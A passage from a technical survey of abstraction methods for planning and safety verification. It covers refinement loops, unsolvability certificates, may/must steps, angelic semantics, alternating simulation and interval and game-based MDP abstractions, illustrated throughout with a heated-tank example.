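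The loop therefore did not produce the best planner in this comparison, though Seipp and Helmert cite later versions that beat the pattern databases by dividing the costs in several ways and taking the highest estimate. The choice of counterexample also matters. Many abstract plans may be optimal, and the original method picks one arbitrarily. *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions* (Speck and Seipp, 2022) shows that a more informed choice is critical in both theory and practice, and that a planner can try out all the optimal abstract plans at once.

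The method is now standard enough that Helmert and Röger (2025) teach it in *Planning and Optimization E14. Cartesian Abstractions* as a way to compute an abstraction tailored to a problem, or to solve the problem outright. It is harder to apply to robots that must reason about geometry. According to *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning* (2022), planners had used these refinement-based estimates only with propositional variables, and researchers had only recently begun to explore similar methods for problems that combine planning with robot motion.

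### Checking a proof that no plan exists

If the goal is a bad state, a proof that no plan exists is a safety proof. Anyone can check a plan by carrying it out in the model, but a planner that reports "no plan" may have a bug. To discourage guessing, the 2016 competition for detecting unsolvable problems disqualified a planner from a whole domain if it wrongly reported a problem as unsolvable.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, proposed that planners provide evidence that a separate program can check. Their basic certificate is a set of concrete states with three properties:

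1. It contains the initial state.
2. It contains no goal state.
3. No action leads from a state inside the set to a state outside it.

A run that starts inside such a set can never leave it, so it never reaches a goal. Suppose the tank starts with its valve open, and the "goal" is the bad state with the heater on and the valve closed. The set of all states with an open valve, regardless of the power or the heater, is then a certificate because neither action closes the valve.

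A certificate exists exactly when the problem is unsolvable, since the set of all reachable states then has the three properties. A useful certificate is often an over-approximation of the reachable states, a larger set with a shorter description. An abstract model can supply such a set, consisting of all concrete states whose abstract states have no path to an abstract goal. Every concrete step has an abstract counterpart, so no step leads out of this set.

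The checker tests the set against the concrete actions, so its result doesn't depend on the abstraction being sound. This would catch the false proof caused by deleting "if q is 1" from open_valve. In that abstract model, the valve is always open after the first step of plan A, so the proposed set contains only open-valve states from then on. A checker that extended the three tests to conditional effects and tracked the plan's steps would apply the original open_valve with the power off. The valve would stay closed, so the resulting state would be outside the set and the checker would reject the certificate.

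Checking each state would take too long, so the certificate describes the set with a formula or a decision diagram. Eriksson and colleagues prove that, for several common formats, checking takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate and the problem. They tested two planning methods on 702 unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes for each planner run and four hours for the checker.

| Source of the estimates | Solved without certificates | Solved with certificates | Certificates verified |
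|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring delete effects | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

Certificates therefore added significant overhead to these early programs, which the researchers had not optimised much. With merge-and-shrink, the checker confirmed 155 results, about 70% as many as the planner could obtain without certificates.

Researchers have since extended the idea. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates that prove no plan costs less than a given amount. Such a certificate, together with a valid plan of that cost, proves the plan optimal. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers problems in which actions take time.

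### Neural networks that choose actions

An *action policy* chooses an action in every state, whereas a plan lists its actions in advance. In 2022, Vinzent, Hoffmann and colleagues used predicate abstraction to check whether a neural network policy can lead to a bad state. They added counterexample-guided refinement in 2023.

The abstract model needs a step only if the network chooses the corresponding action in some concrete state where the step is possible. A solver must analyze both the network and the action to check this. Suppose a network controls the tank, and the solver proves that it never chooses start_heater while the valve is closed. The abstract model then has no step from (0,0) to (0,1), so a tank that starts in (0,0) is safe regardless of the power. If the solver can't determine whether a step is needed, the abstract model must include it, as in Graf and Saidi's method.

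A counterexample can also be spurious even when the concrete model allows the whole run, if the network would have selected a different action somewhere along it. The refinement then has to separate states in which the network selects different actions.

### The need for a concrete model

The loop partly answers Srivastava's objection. Suppose that, in the coarse model, the robot's arm might knock over a glass. A geometric program can replay the movement, and if the arm stays clear of the glass, the refinement needs to add only the detail that rules out this collision. There is no need to work out what happens to every other object in the room. Srivastava makes a similar proposal and reports that it produced a competitive planner for robot tasks.

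False alarms only add computation as long as a more accurate model is available and the refinement loop ends in time. In a room where almost every object affects the movement, the refined model may grow nearly as large as the concrete one. Without a concrete model, nobody can replay a counterexample to check whether it is a false alarm. This is the difficulty when the missing detail is in the world but not in any model.

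An inaccurate concrete model can also make refinement harmful. Suppose the engineers assume that the tank's power is always on at the start, but it sometimes fails. The coarse model without q produces a correct warning that plan A may start the heater with the valve closed. The replay relies on the engineers' assumption, so the loop classifies the warning as spurious, restores q, and proves plan A safe, even though the real tank can reach the bad state. Plan B avoids this problem because the model without q already proves it safe, so the loop ends before using the assumption about the power.

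## Abstractions for choosing actions as well as proving safety

People often use a world model both to find a plan and to prove that the plan is safe. An over-approximation is enough for the proof, but planning also requires an assumption about who picks among an action's possible outcomes. Under an *angelic* reading, the agent picks, so the planner may return a plan that relies on a run the concrete model doesn't have. Under a *demonic* reading, a hostile environment picks, so the plans it returns work as long as the concrete agent can take the same actions, but the planner may miss plans that exist.

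### The tank with a power switch

In the tank model without q, suppose that the power is unknown at the start and the goal is to turn the heater on without ever reaching a bad state. The agent has to get from (0,0) to (1,1) while avoiding (0,1). Under the demonic reading, a planner can work backwards from the goal:

- From (1,0), success is certain, because start_heater leads only to (1,1).
- From (0,0), it is not. Start_heater leads to the bad state, and open_valve may leave the valve shut.

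So no plan is certain to succeed. The agent could keep trying open_valve and start the heater only once the valve is open, which is safe but may go on forever. With the power off, every attempt on the concrete tank fails, so the agent can't assume that an action that can succeed in the abstraction will eventually do so.

With the power_on action from the earlier example, the concrete tank has a plan that always works: power_on, open_valve, start_heater. The abstract model can't represent that the power is on, so the planner still finds no plan that is certain to succeed. Under the angelic reading, the planner would find the plan, but it would also find one for the tank without a power switch, where no plan is certain to work.

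### May and must steps

A model can separate the two questions by having two kinds of step. *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988) introduced this idea for specifications, and its models became known as *modal transition systems*. An implementation has to include every must step and is allowed to include any may step. Every must step is also a may step, so at least one implementation always exists.

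*20 Years of Modal and Mixed Specifications* (Antonik, Huth and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with two specifications of a measurement system. The first describes how the system receives a request, polls a sensor and reports the value. The second requires the system to log every value it polls. If each specification lists exactly what the system does, no system satisfies both, because the first has no logging and the second has no requests. A system that does all of these things satisfies both if the first specification also allows logging and the second also allows requests and reports.

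For an abstraction, the concrete model serves as the implementation, and the two kinds of step work like the may and must steps of Ball and colleagues. An abstract state has a may step if at least one of the concrete states it represents can take that step, so may steps can be used to prove safety. It has a must step only if all of those concrete states can take it, so if a run of must steps reaches the goal, some concrete run does too.

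| Action in the tank without q | May lead to | Must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| open_valve from (0,0) | (0,0) or (1,0) | – |
| start_heater from (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| start_heater from (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,1) |

With both kinds of step, a model checker can return three answers. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), a claim about the next state is true if it holds after every may step, false if it fails after some must step, and otherwise unknown. For example, the claim that the next state is safe is true for start_heater from (1,0) and false for start_heater from (0,0). The claim that open_valve opens the valve is unknown from (0,0), so the model needs more detail, in this case q.

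Must steps can be too strict because each has to lead to one particular abstract state. *Expressiveness and Completeness in Abstraction* (2012) covers a looser kind of step, which leads to a set of abstract states without fixing which one is reached. Open_valve has such a step from (0,0) to the set containing (0,0) and (1,0). With this step, we can prove that the agent can always try the valve while the heater stays off, which we cannot prove with the must steps in the table.

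A must step guarantees that a matching concrete step exists, but that may not be enough for a planner. If the concrete action has several outcomes, the one that occurs may not be the matching one.

### Upper and lower bounds on an action

In 2007, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe proposed an *angelic semantics* for planning with *high-level actions*. A high-level action stands for several sequences of concrete actions, and the agent chooses among them. For the tank, "get the valve open" could stand for open_valve alone or for power_on followed by open_valve.

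Let R be the set of states that the agent can reach by filling in a high-level plan in one way or another. Computing R exactly may take too long, so the planner uses a lower bound L and an upper bound U, with L ⊆ R ⊆ U. If G is the set of goal states, there are three cases:

- If U and G have no state in common, no way of filling in the plan works, and the planner rejects it.
- If L and G have a state in common, at least one way works, and the planner accepts the plan.
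- Otherwise, the planner fills in some of the detail and computes tighter bounds.

U needs to contain at least one goal state, and one is enough because the agent chooses how to fill in the plan. If the environment chose, every state in U would have to be a goal state.

When q is hidden, an abstract state belongs in the lower bound only if the agent can reach it whether the power is on or off. Starting from (0,0), the bounds for two plans are:

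| Plan | Upper bound | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start_heater | (0,1) | (0,1) | Reject |
| Get the valve open, start_heater (no power switch) | (0,1), (1,1) | Empty | Undecided |
| Get the valve open, start_heater (with power switch) | (0,1), (1,1) | (1,1) | Accept |

The planner now finds the plan it missed before. The lower bound treats power_on and open_valve as a unit, so the abstract state between them doesn't need to record whether the power is on.

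A later paper by the same researchers (abstract in AAAI's *All Papers*) adds cost bounds, which let a planner also prove that a high-level plan is optimal. High-level plans are much shorter than concrete ones, so an agent can look further ahead with the same computation.

A plan that the planner accepts can still have unsafe versions. The upper bound in the last row still contains the bad state (0,1), which the agent reaches if it skips power_on while the power is off. The bounds also cover only the states at the end of each high-level action. Suppose the agent can restore the power only with the reset action from the earlier example, which switches on the heater too. Reset followed by open_valve ends in the goal state (1,1), so the planner would accept it, even though it passes through (0,1). To prove safety, the planner needs an upper bound on all the states the agent passes through.

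### When the agent controls a dropped variable

Srivastava and colleagues use angelic outcomes for dropped variables, in addition to the demonic ones their rewriting rules produce. They separate two choices. The agent chooses the action's arguments, such as the side from which a robot approaches a block. The environment chooses the hidden part of the state. If E(x, s) is the effect of an action with arguments x in hidden state s, the abstract effect is

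agent chooses x, then environment chooses s: E(x, s).

For the robot, the dropped condition tests whether the agent chose the left side. The hidden state makes no difference, so the agent controls where the gripper ends up. The tank's open_valve takes no arguments and its effect depends only on q, so the agent has nothing to choose and the outcome is purely demonic.

Adding power_on does not change this for open_valve on its own, because the agent sets q with an earlier action. The angelic reading is justified for power_on and open_valve together, so a planner can treat the valve's opening as the agent's choice if it always inserts power_on before open_valve when it fills in the plan.

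Srivastava and colleagues also define when a dropped condition is in the agent's control. Roughly, in every state the agent must be able to choose arguments that make the condition true and, if the action has an effect when the condition is false, arguments that make it false. Suppose open_valve takes one of two power supplies as its argument, and exactly one supply is live. The condition is then in the agent's control, and an agent that can see which supply is live can always open the valve. An agent that can't see it may pick the dead supply and then start the heater with the valve closed. The formula above handles this correctly, because the environment chooses the hidden state after the agent has chosen a supply. Letting the agent choose the outcome directly would assume that it knows the hidden state.

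If the tank has no power switch, an angelic reading of open_valve gives the same false guarantee for plan A as deleting the condition "if q is 1". Under the angelic reading, the abstract model is still an over-approximation because it contains a counterpart of the run into the bad state. The proof fails because it covers only the outcomes that the agent would pick. An angelic reading therefore needs a separate proof that the agent controls q in the concrete model. For instance, if power_on works only when a circuit breaker is closed, a modeller who has dropped the breaker might wrongly conclude that the agent can always turn on the power.

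### Alternating simulation

In 1998, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, gave a general condition under which what an agent can force in one model carries over to another. They treat each step of a system as a move in a game between its components. Their relation, *alternating simulation*, compares two models through a second game, between a challenger and a defender. Applied to an abstract and a concrete model, each round goes as follows:

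1. The challenger picks a move for the agent in the abstract model.
2. The defender picks a move for the agent in the concrete model.
3. The challenger picks the environment's response in the concrete model.
4. The defender has to find a response in the abstract model that leads to a matching state.

If the defender can keep playing forever, the agent can force in the concrete model whatever it can force in the abstract one. The abstract model therefore has to under-approximate the agent's moves and over-approximate the environment's. The condition reduces to the one for must steps if the agent makes all the choices, and to the one for may steps if the environment does. Antonik and colleagues call the rule for implementing a modal specification "strikingly similar" to the two-player version of alternating simulation.

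For the tank without q, the demonic version of open_valve passes the test because the defender can copy the agent's move and the abstract model has an outcome for either value of q. With the angelic version, the challenger can choose "open_valve, and the valve opens" as the agent's move. If the power is off and there is no switch, no concrete move matches this, so the defender loses. With a switch, the defender can answer with power_on followed by open_valve, if the game counts the two as one move.

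Alur and colleagues prove that a program can check alternating simulation between finite models in polynomial time. They also define a logic for stating what a given group of agents can force, and prove that the relation holds exactly when every such property carries over. Whether it holds can depend on the group chosen. In one of their examples, two processes each control one yes-or-no variable. If the second process gains control of both variables in one state, it can still force everything it could before, but the first process can't. Likewise, a guarantee for two agents working together may fail for one of them alone.

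The same idea works for models with probabilities, where the environment can choose from a set of distributions that includes the true one, as in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026).

### Abstract actions that stand for programs

In *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023) let one abstract action stand for a concrete program. They split every action into a choice by the agent and a reaction by the environment. In their example, a driver wants to get from location 11 to location 13. Any drive may cause a flat tyre, and only locations 21, 22 and 31 have a spare. The abstract action "drive and try to fix" stands for a program that drives to the next location and changes the tyre if it is flat and a spare is available.

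The short route through location 12 is a *weak plan*, which succeeds under some outcomes but not all. A flat tyre on the way to 12 would strand the driver there. The longer route through 21, 31 and 22 is a strong plan, because each stop has a spare.

Banihashemi and colleagues prove that any strong abstract plan can be turned into a strong concrete one if the models match step for step in both directions and the agent can always finish the program behind an abstract action, however the environment reacts. For example, the driver must be able to complete the drive whether or not the tyre goes flat.

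*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* also shows that, when every action has a single outcome and the models match, the planner can fill in each abstract action independently. For a plan of ten abstract actions with five candidate programs each, it has to consider at most 50 programs instead of nearly ten million combinations. This is a stronger guarantee than downward refinement, which only rules out backtracking between levels on solvable problems.

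### Sound and complete abstractions for generalized planning

Researchers in this line of work use "sound" in another sense. An abstraction is sound if every concrete model has an abstract model that matches it step for step in both directions, and complete if every abstract model has a matching concrete one. Plans and safety proofs both carry over from a sound abstraction, but a safety proof covers only the states between abstract actions, in concrete runs that follow those actions.

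Most of the recent work concerns *generalized planning*, which looks for a single plan that solves many similar problems, such as moving any number of balls between rooms. In *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first automatic method that guarantees both soundness and completeness. It takes one planning problem, groups interchangeable objects into *bags*, and replaces each bag with a counter. For example, all white balls in room 1 that need to go to room 2 form one bag, and its counter goes down by one when the robot picks up a ball from it.

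The abstract model no longer records which ball the robot picks up. This is harmless because every ball in the bag leads to the same abstract state, whether the agent or the environment chooses it.

The guarantee requires three conditions:

- For at least one type of object, no fact or action involves two objects of that type.
- The facts about each object of such a type fall into groups of alternatives, of which exactly one is true. A ball, for instance, is always either in one room or in one gripper. The alternatives must hold at the start and after every action.
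- No action changes a counter by more than one.

Dong and colleagues call a type that meets the first two conditions *baggable*. Blocks in Blocksworld are not baggable, because the relation "on" involves two blocks.

Counters can also introduce impossible states. If each gripper holds at most one ball, the number of balls being carried always equals the number of full grippers. The abstract planning language can't express this equation, so a model with separate counters would allow three carried balls and two full grippers. Dong and colleagues avoid this by counting pairs of a ball and the gripper holding it.

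A plan provably solves the abstract problem if and only if its concrete version solves every problem with the same bags, whatever the bags' sizes. Tests of the method covered nine planning domains, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory.

| Domain | Seconds to build the abstraction | Did the solver find a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| TyreWorld | 0.01 | Yes |
| Ferry | 0.01 to 0.02 | With two locations, but not with six |
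| Gripper | 0.01 to 0.11 | Only in simpler versions |
| Logistics | 0.06 | No, out of time |
| Transport, Elevators, Floortile | 1.3 to 3.0 on average | No, out of time |
| Nomystery, Zenotravel | 5.7 to 6.7 on average | No, out of memory |

Building the abstraction was quick even for very large problems. In Nomystery, the abstraction reduced an average of 283 million concrete actions to about 3,650 abstract ones, and building it took under seven seconds. Adding objects to existing bags made little difference, since the abstract problem stays the same. One Gripper problem took 16 seconds to solve with 10 balls and grippers, and 19 seconds with 22.

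Solving the abstract problem was much harder. In one version of Gripper, the solver ran out of memory on a problem with only ten counters, two yes-or-no variables and 13 actions. Better solvers would probably help, but whether a problem with counters of this kind has a solution is undecidable in general. The solver's test for whether a plan ever ends may therefore return "unknown".

Other researchers have looked for abstractions outside this restricted class. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (2022) starts from an existing abstraction and tries to prove it sound. In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (2026), Cui, Xia and colleagues had language models write the abstractions. A program solved each abstract problem, tried the plan on a few training problems, and reported any errors to the language model,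 which had up to ten attempts to fix them.

With this debugging, GPT-5.2's abstractions solved every test problem in three of seven domains, 85% in a fourth and 40% in a fifth. Without it, they solved 70% and 75% in two domains, 15% in another, and none in the rest. Debugging didn't help in the other two domains, Spanner and Forest, which exposed limits of both the format and the language models. Forest needs the distance between two points, which the format can't express. In Spanner, walking to the next spanner may take several concrete actions, but the format lets an abstract action stand for only one.

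Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee correct abstractions. It checks them only on the training problems, and their definition of "sound" requires only that abstract steps have concrete matches. In Spanner, GPT-5.2 often treated one-way links between locations as two-way, which adds false steps to the abstraction. Testing plans can expose such an error if a plan uses a false step. But if the abstraction lacks a step into a bad state, the plans may still work on every training problem, so debugging may never reveal the error.

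## Probabilities: averaging over a dropped variable or bounding it

In a nondeterministic model, a fault that occurs once in a billion runs counts the same as one that occurs daily, and either one prevents a safety proof. If engineers cannot rule a fault out, they can ask how likely it is. The safety claim then becomes an upper bound on the probability of failure, for example that the tank has at most a 2% chance of failing within ten steps.

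The usual model for such claims is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability T(t | s, u) that action u leads from state s to state t. For each s and u, these probabilities add up to 1. Most MDPs also attach a reward to states or actions. For a given policy, the probability Fₖ(s) of reaching a bad state within k steps of s follows from three rules:

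- If s is bad, Fₖ(s) = 1.
- If s is not bad, F₀(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, Fₖ₊₁(s) is the sum of T(t | s, u) · Fₖ(t) over all states t, where u is the action the policy chooses in s.

### Two ways to merge states

Let P(s, u, b) be the probability that action u leads from the concrete state s into the group of states that the abstract state b represents. If P is the same for all the concrete states behind an abstract state a, the abstract model can simply use that number. If it differs, the modeller can do one of two things:

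- average the values of P, with weights that add up to 1;
- keep the range from the smallest value to the largest.

Suppose the tank's heater has a cooling fan. In each step, the tank fails with probability 0.01 if the fan is on and 0.3 if it is off. The modeller drops the fan from the model. According to the logs, the fan was on 90% of the time, so the average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039 per step. Over ten steps, the averaged model gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.961¹⁰, or about 33%. The true figure depends on how the fan is used:

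| Fan | True probability of failure in ten steps | Averaged model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 10% | 33% | 10% to 97% |
| On in 90% of runs, off in the rest | 18% | 33% | 10% to 97% |
| Set at random before each step, on 90% of the time | 33% | 33% | 10% to 97% |
| Always off | 97% | 33% | 10% to 97% |

The average is right only in the third row. In the second row, the fan is on just as often, but when it is off in a run, it stays off, so the failures are concentrated in a few runs. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues point out in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* that the value computed from averages is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true value.

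### Why the weights depend on the policy

The last row is the dangerous one, and a planner can easily end up there. Suppose it must run the tank as cheaply as possible while keeping the ten-step failure probability below 40%. Switching the fan off saves electricity, and in the averaged model the risk stays at 33%, so the planner switches it off. But the 33% was accurate for the way the old operator used the fan, and with the fan off the tank almost certainly fails.

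In *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, Dearden and Boutilier identified a circular dependency. The probability of moving from one group of states to another generally depends on how likely each state in the first group is, which in turn depends on the policy the planner is trying to find.

They avoid the problem by choosing carefully what to drop. Their method, which extends Knoblock's way of choosing abstraction levels to MDPs, starts with the facts that matter most to the reward and adds every fact that can influence the probability of a fact already kept. All the states in a group then have the same probability of moving to any other group, so no averaging is needed. In their example, a robot fetches coffee and may get wet in the rain. Dropping the rain, the umbrella and whether the robot is wet reduces 64 states to 8. Like cone-of-influence reduction, the method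 cannot drop a variable that influences one it keeps. In the tank example, it would keep the fan because the fan influences failure.

Averaging also does little harm if the merged states are nearly alike. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound for this case. If the rewards and transition probabilities of merged states differ by at most η, a policy that is optimal in the averaged model loses at most

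(2η + 2γ(n − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

in total reward, where n is the number of abstract states and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less. Take two abstract states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than 10. With η = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.38. For the fan, η is at least 0.29, and the bound is 110, which says nothing.

### Interval models

In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) proposed keeping the range by giving each step a lower and an upper probability. Their model is now usually called an *interval MDP*. They applied it to merged states in a companion paper, *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*. The interval for a step from *a* to *b* under action *u* runs from the smallest to the largest *P*(*s*, *u*, *b*) over all the concrete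 states *s* that *a* represents. This is the probabilistic counterpart of existential abstraction, since the upper end is above 0 exactly when some concrete state represented by *a* can step into *b*.

To find the worst case, a program repeatedly updates an estimate of how likely failure is from each abstract state. At each update, it picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose an action has three possible results:

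| Result | Interval | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.01 to 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Overheated | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Normal | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.50 |

The program first gives every result its lower probability, for a total of 0.56. It then adds as much as it can to the worst result, failure, and gives the remaining 0.15 to the next worst. Givan and his co-authors developed this method for rewards, and Wu and Koutsoukos (2008) extended it to the probability of reaching a given set of states.

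The result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure. Let Uₖ(a) be the worst-case probability of failing within k steps from the abstract state a, with a counted as bad if any concrete state behind it is bad. The claim is that Fₖ(s) ≤ Uₖ(a) for every concrete state s behind a. It holds for k = 0 because of the labelling. If it holds for k, and neither state is bad, then

Fₖ₊₁(s) ≤ Σ P(s, u, b) · Uₖ(b) ≤ Uₖ₊₁(a),

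where the sum runs over all abstract states b. The first inequality holds because no concrete state behind b has a failure probability above Uₖ(b). The second holds because the numbers P(s, u, b) all lie within their intervals, and Uₖ₊₁(a) is the largest sum that any permitted choice can give.

This argument uses no weights, so it doesn't matter how often the system visits each concrete state. If the program also takes the worst action at every step, the bound covers every policy, including one that switches the fan off. For the tank, this bound is 97%. A planner using the interval model still has no reason to leave the fan on, but it can no longer report a risk below 40%.

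Like other over-approximations, the interval model can be too loose to prove a property that holds. The true figure with the fan always on is 10%, but the interval model can't establish this because it allows the fan to be off at every step. To prove the tank acceptably safe, the modeller has to put the fan variable back into the model.

Restoring detail is less straightforward than in models without probabilities, where splitting an abstract state never adds runs. Tagorti and colleagues tried to prove that splitting always improves the bounds of an interval MDP, but instead proved that it can make them worse. Their example has three states that each earn a reward of 1 per step and stay within the group with probability 0.7. If all three are merged, the bounds coincide at the exact total reward, 3.33. If one state is split off, the range for the remaining pair can be as wide as 2.25 to 5.29,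 because the intervals now limit the probability of moving to each part separately and don't require the two probabilities to add up to 0.7. Every split makes the bounds worse in this example, though they remain valid.

Bounding can also help when the only goal is a high reward. According to *RAAM*, a 2014 paper on merged states in reinforcement learning, planning for the worst case reduces the guaranteed limit on lost reward by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

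### Game-based abstraction

An interval MDP does not record which probabilities belong to the same concrete state. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker keep this information by turning the abstract model into a two-player game in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*. In each abstract state, the first player picks one of the concrete states grouped there, a choice introduced by the abstraction. The second player then picks an action available in that concrete state, a choice already present in the original model, and the action's probabilities determine the next abstract state.

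In Tagorti and colleagues' example, this game would give the exact value no matter how one splits the group, because the probability of staying in the group is 0.7 from every concrete state the first player can pick.

Separating the players also gives separate bounds for the best and the worst policy. One of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' examples asks how likely a small MDP is to reach certain target states. If we treat those states as failures, the bounds are:

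| | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.7 (both players minimise) | 0.789 | 0.889 (the first maximises, the second minimises) |
| Worst policy | 0.889 (the first minimises, the second maximises) | 0.947 | 1 (both maximise) |

If a single player made both choices, one could conclude only that both values lie between 0.7 and 1.

The upper bounds hold for much the same reason as in an interval MDP. The first player can always pick the concrete state the system is in, so if that player maximises the probability of failure, the result is at least as high as the real system's probability of failure.

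The upper bound for the best policy is guaranteed only for an agent that can see the concrete state, because the second player moves after the first and sees that state. In the earlier tank with two power supplies, the second player always picks the live one, so the bound on failure is 0, which is wrong for an agent that can't see which supply is live. Interval value iteration, the method of Givan and colleagues, chooses an action for the whole abstract state before it picks the worst probabilities, so its policies need only the abstract state.

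Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested the game on Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a new device choose its own network address. The device picks an address at random and asks four times whether anyone is using it. If the messages get lost, it may take an address that is already in use. The abstract model records only whether an address is free or taken, and how many devices have yet to receive the message. With 8 existing devices and 64 addresses, this reduced 838,905 states to 881. The true probability of ending up with a taken address was about 0.0013%, and the abstract model gave an upper bound of 0.0062%. The bound is nearly five times too high but probably good enough for most purposes. The prototype had to build the full model first, so it did not yet help with models too large to build.

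The gap between the lower and upper bounds shows where an abstraction is too coarse. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) added a refinement loop to the method.

### Bounds for neural network controllers

Averages are especially risky for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because training changes which states it visits. The most mature tools check single decisions, but Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can pass a check at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors build up.

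Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early method for checking several steps. They assumed an exact physical model and a controller whose actions sometimes go wrong. In their tests, each action ran twice by mistake with probability 0.2. Their program, MOSAIC, works as follows:

1. Divide the possible starting states into boxes, each of which gives every variable a range of values.
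2. Split each box until the neural network provably chooses the same action throughout each part.
3. For each part, compute a box that contains every state the action can lead to, once for the normal case and once for the fault.
4. Repeat from step 2 for the new boxes. Count a box as failed if it contains any failure state.

The result is an MDP in which the choice at each box determines which part of the box the system is in. An induction like the one for interval MDPs shows that the highest failure probability over all such choices is an upper bound for every concrete state in the box. If the bound is too high to be useful, the program splits the starting box and tries again.

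They tested the program on two standard control problems, keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a cart. For the pendulum, it proved that failure was impossible within seven steps from part of the starting region, and refinement enlarged that part. For the cart, the bound was close to zero over large parts of the region. The pendulum model grew to about 225,000 abstract states, and the runs took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. Seven steps is very short for a controller that should run indefinitely. In later work, Marzari and colleagues describe the same difficulty, that the over-approximation gets coarser as the number of steps grows.

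### Abstractions learned from data

Bacci and Parker's bounds are certain to hold if their physical model and fault probability are correct. Often no such model is available, so the probabilities have to come from data, and several recent methods learn interval MDPs this way. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) covers systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) uses noisy observations of a system whose equations are unknown.

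Such a method has to allow for sampling error and for variation within each abstract state, because the data cover only some of the concrete states it represents. To handle this variation, these methods assume a *Lipschitz bound*, which limits how much the next state can change when the current one changes. Suppose the bound is 2 and an abstract state covers positions within 0.1 of each other. If an observed step from that abstract state ended at 5.03, a step from anywhere else in it, with the same random disturbance, would have ended between 4.83 and 5.23. If this range lies inside one destination, the observation counts towards both the lower and the upper probability of going there. If the range straddles a boundary, the observation counts only towards the upper probabilities of the destinations the range touches. The method then widens the probability intervals to allow for sampling error.

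Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the work this takes by estimating each variable separately. Four variables with 20 ranges each give 160,000 possible destinations but only 80 ranges to estimate. The method requires the variables' random disturbances to be independent. In tests on five systems, including a pendulum and a four-dimensional robot, it guaranteed a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher than a leading method that estimates all the variables jointly. It also used up to 23 times less memory.

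Their bounds hold with a stated confidence. At 99%, at most one data set in a hundred would produce an abstraction with any wrong interval. If the abstraction gives a failure probability of at most 2%, the bound rises to about 3% when the chance of an unlucky data set is included. The confidence does not cover mistakes in the assumptions, such as a Lipschitz bound that is too small. The intervals remain valid when the policy changes because they hold for every concrete state in a region.

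This also requires the data to record the whole state. If the tank's logs left out the fan, steps from the same recorded state would fail with different probabilities depending on what happened earlier, and the assumption of independent disturbances would be false.

A learning agent that sees only abstract states is in that position. Starre and colleagues show that its observations may not be independent, because one outcome can carry information about the hidden state behind the next, so most standard accuracy guarantees for learned models don't apply. They prove that, even with this dependence, the learned probabilities come close, with enough data, to an average over the concrete states, weighted by how often the agent visited each one. For the tank, more data from the old operator would only make the estimate of 0.039 more precise.

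Some methods also measure how far a learned world model is from the real environment. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, warns that current estimates of this error often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds while the policy is changing. In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot that learned its way around a warehouse mostly from the main corridor finds a shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. A small average error over the corridor doesn't show that the model is accurate on the shortcut. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the robot explores and treating poorly covered routes as uncertified, but presents this as a research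 agenda, without a working system.

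## Variables the model never contained

In Delgrange's warehouse example, the robot's world model never included the forklifts, so no abstraction dropped them. The theorems that carry a safety proof from an abstract model to a concrete one can't help here, because they only compare the two models. If both lack the forklifts, the models can match perfectly and the robot can still drive into a forklift.

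### The tank under pressure

Suppose that heating raises the pressure in the tank, and that after a while the pressure pushes the valve shut. Nobody has modelled the pressure, so the concrete model still has three variables and eight states. With the power on, plan B opens the valve, checks that it is open and starts the heater. With states written as (q, v, h), this happens:

- Concrete model: (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1).
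- Real tank: (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1) → (1,0,1), which is bad.

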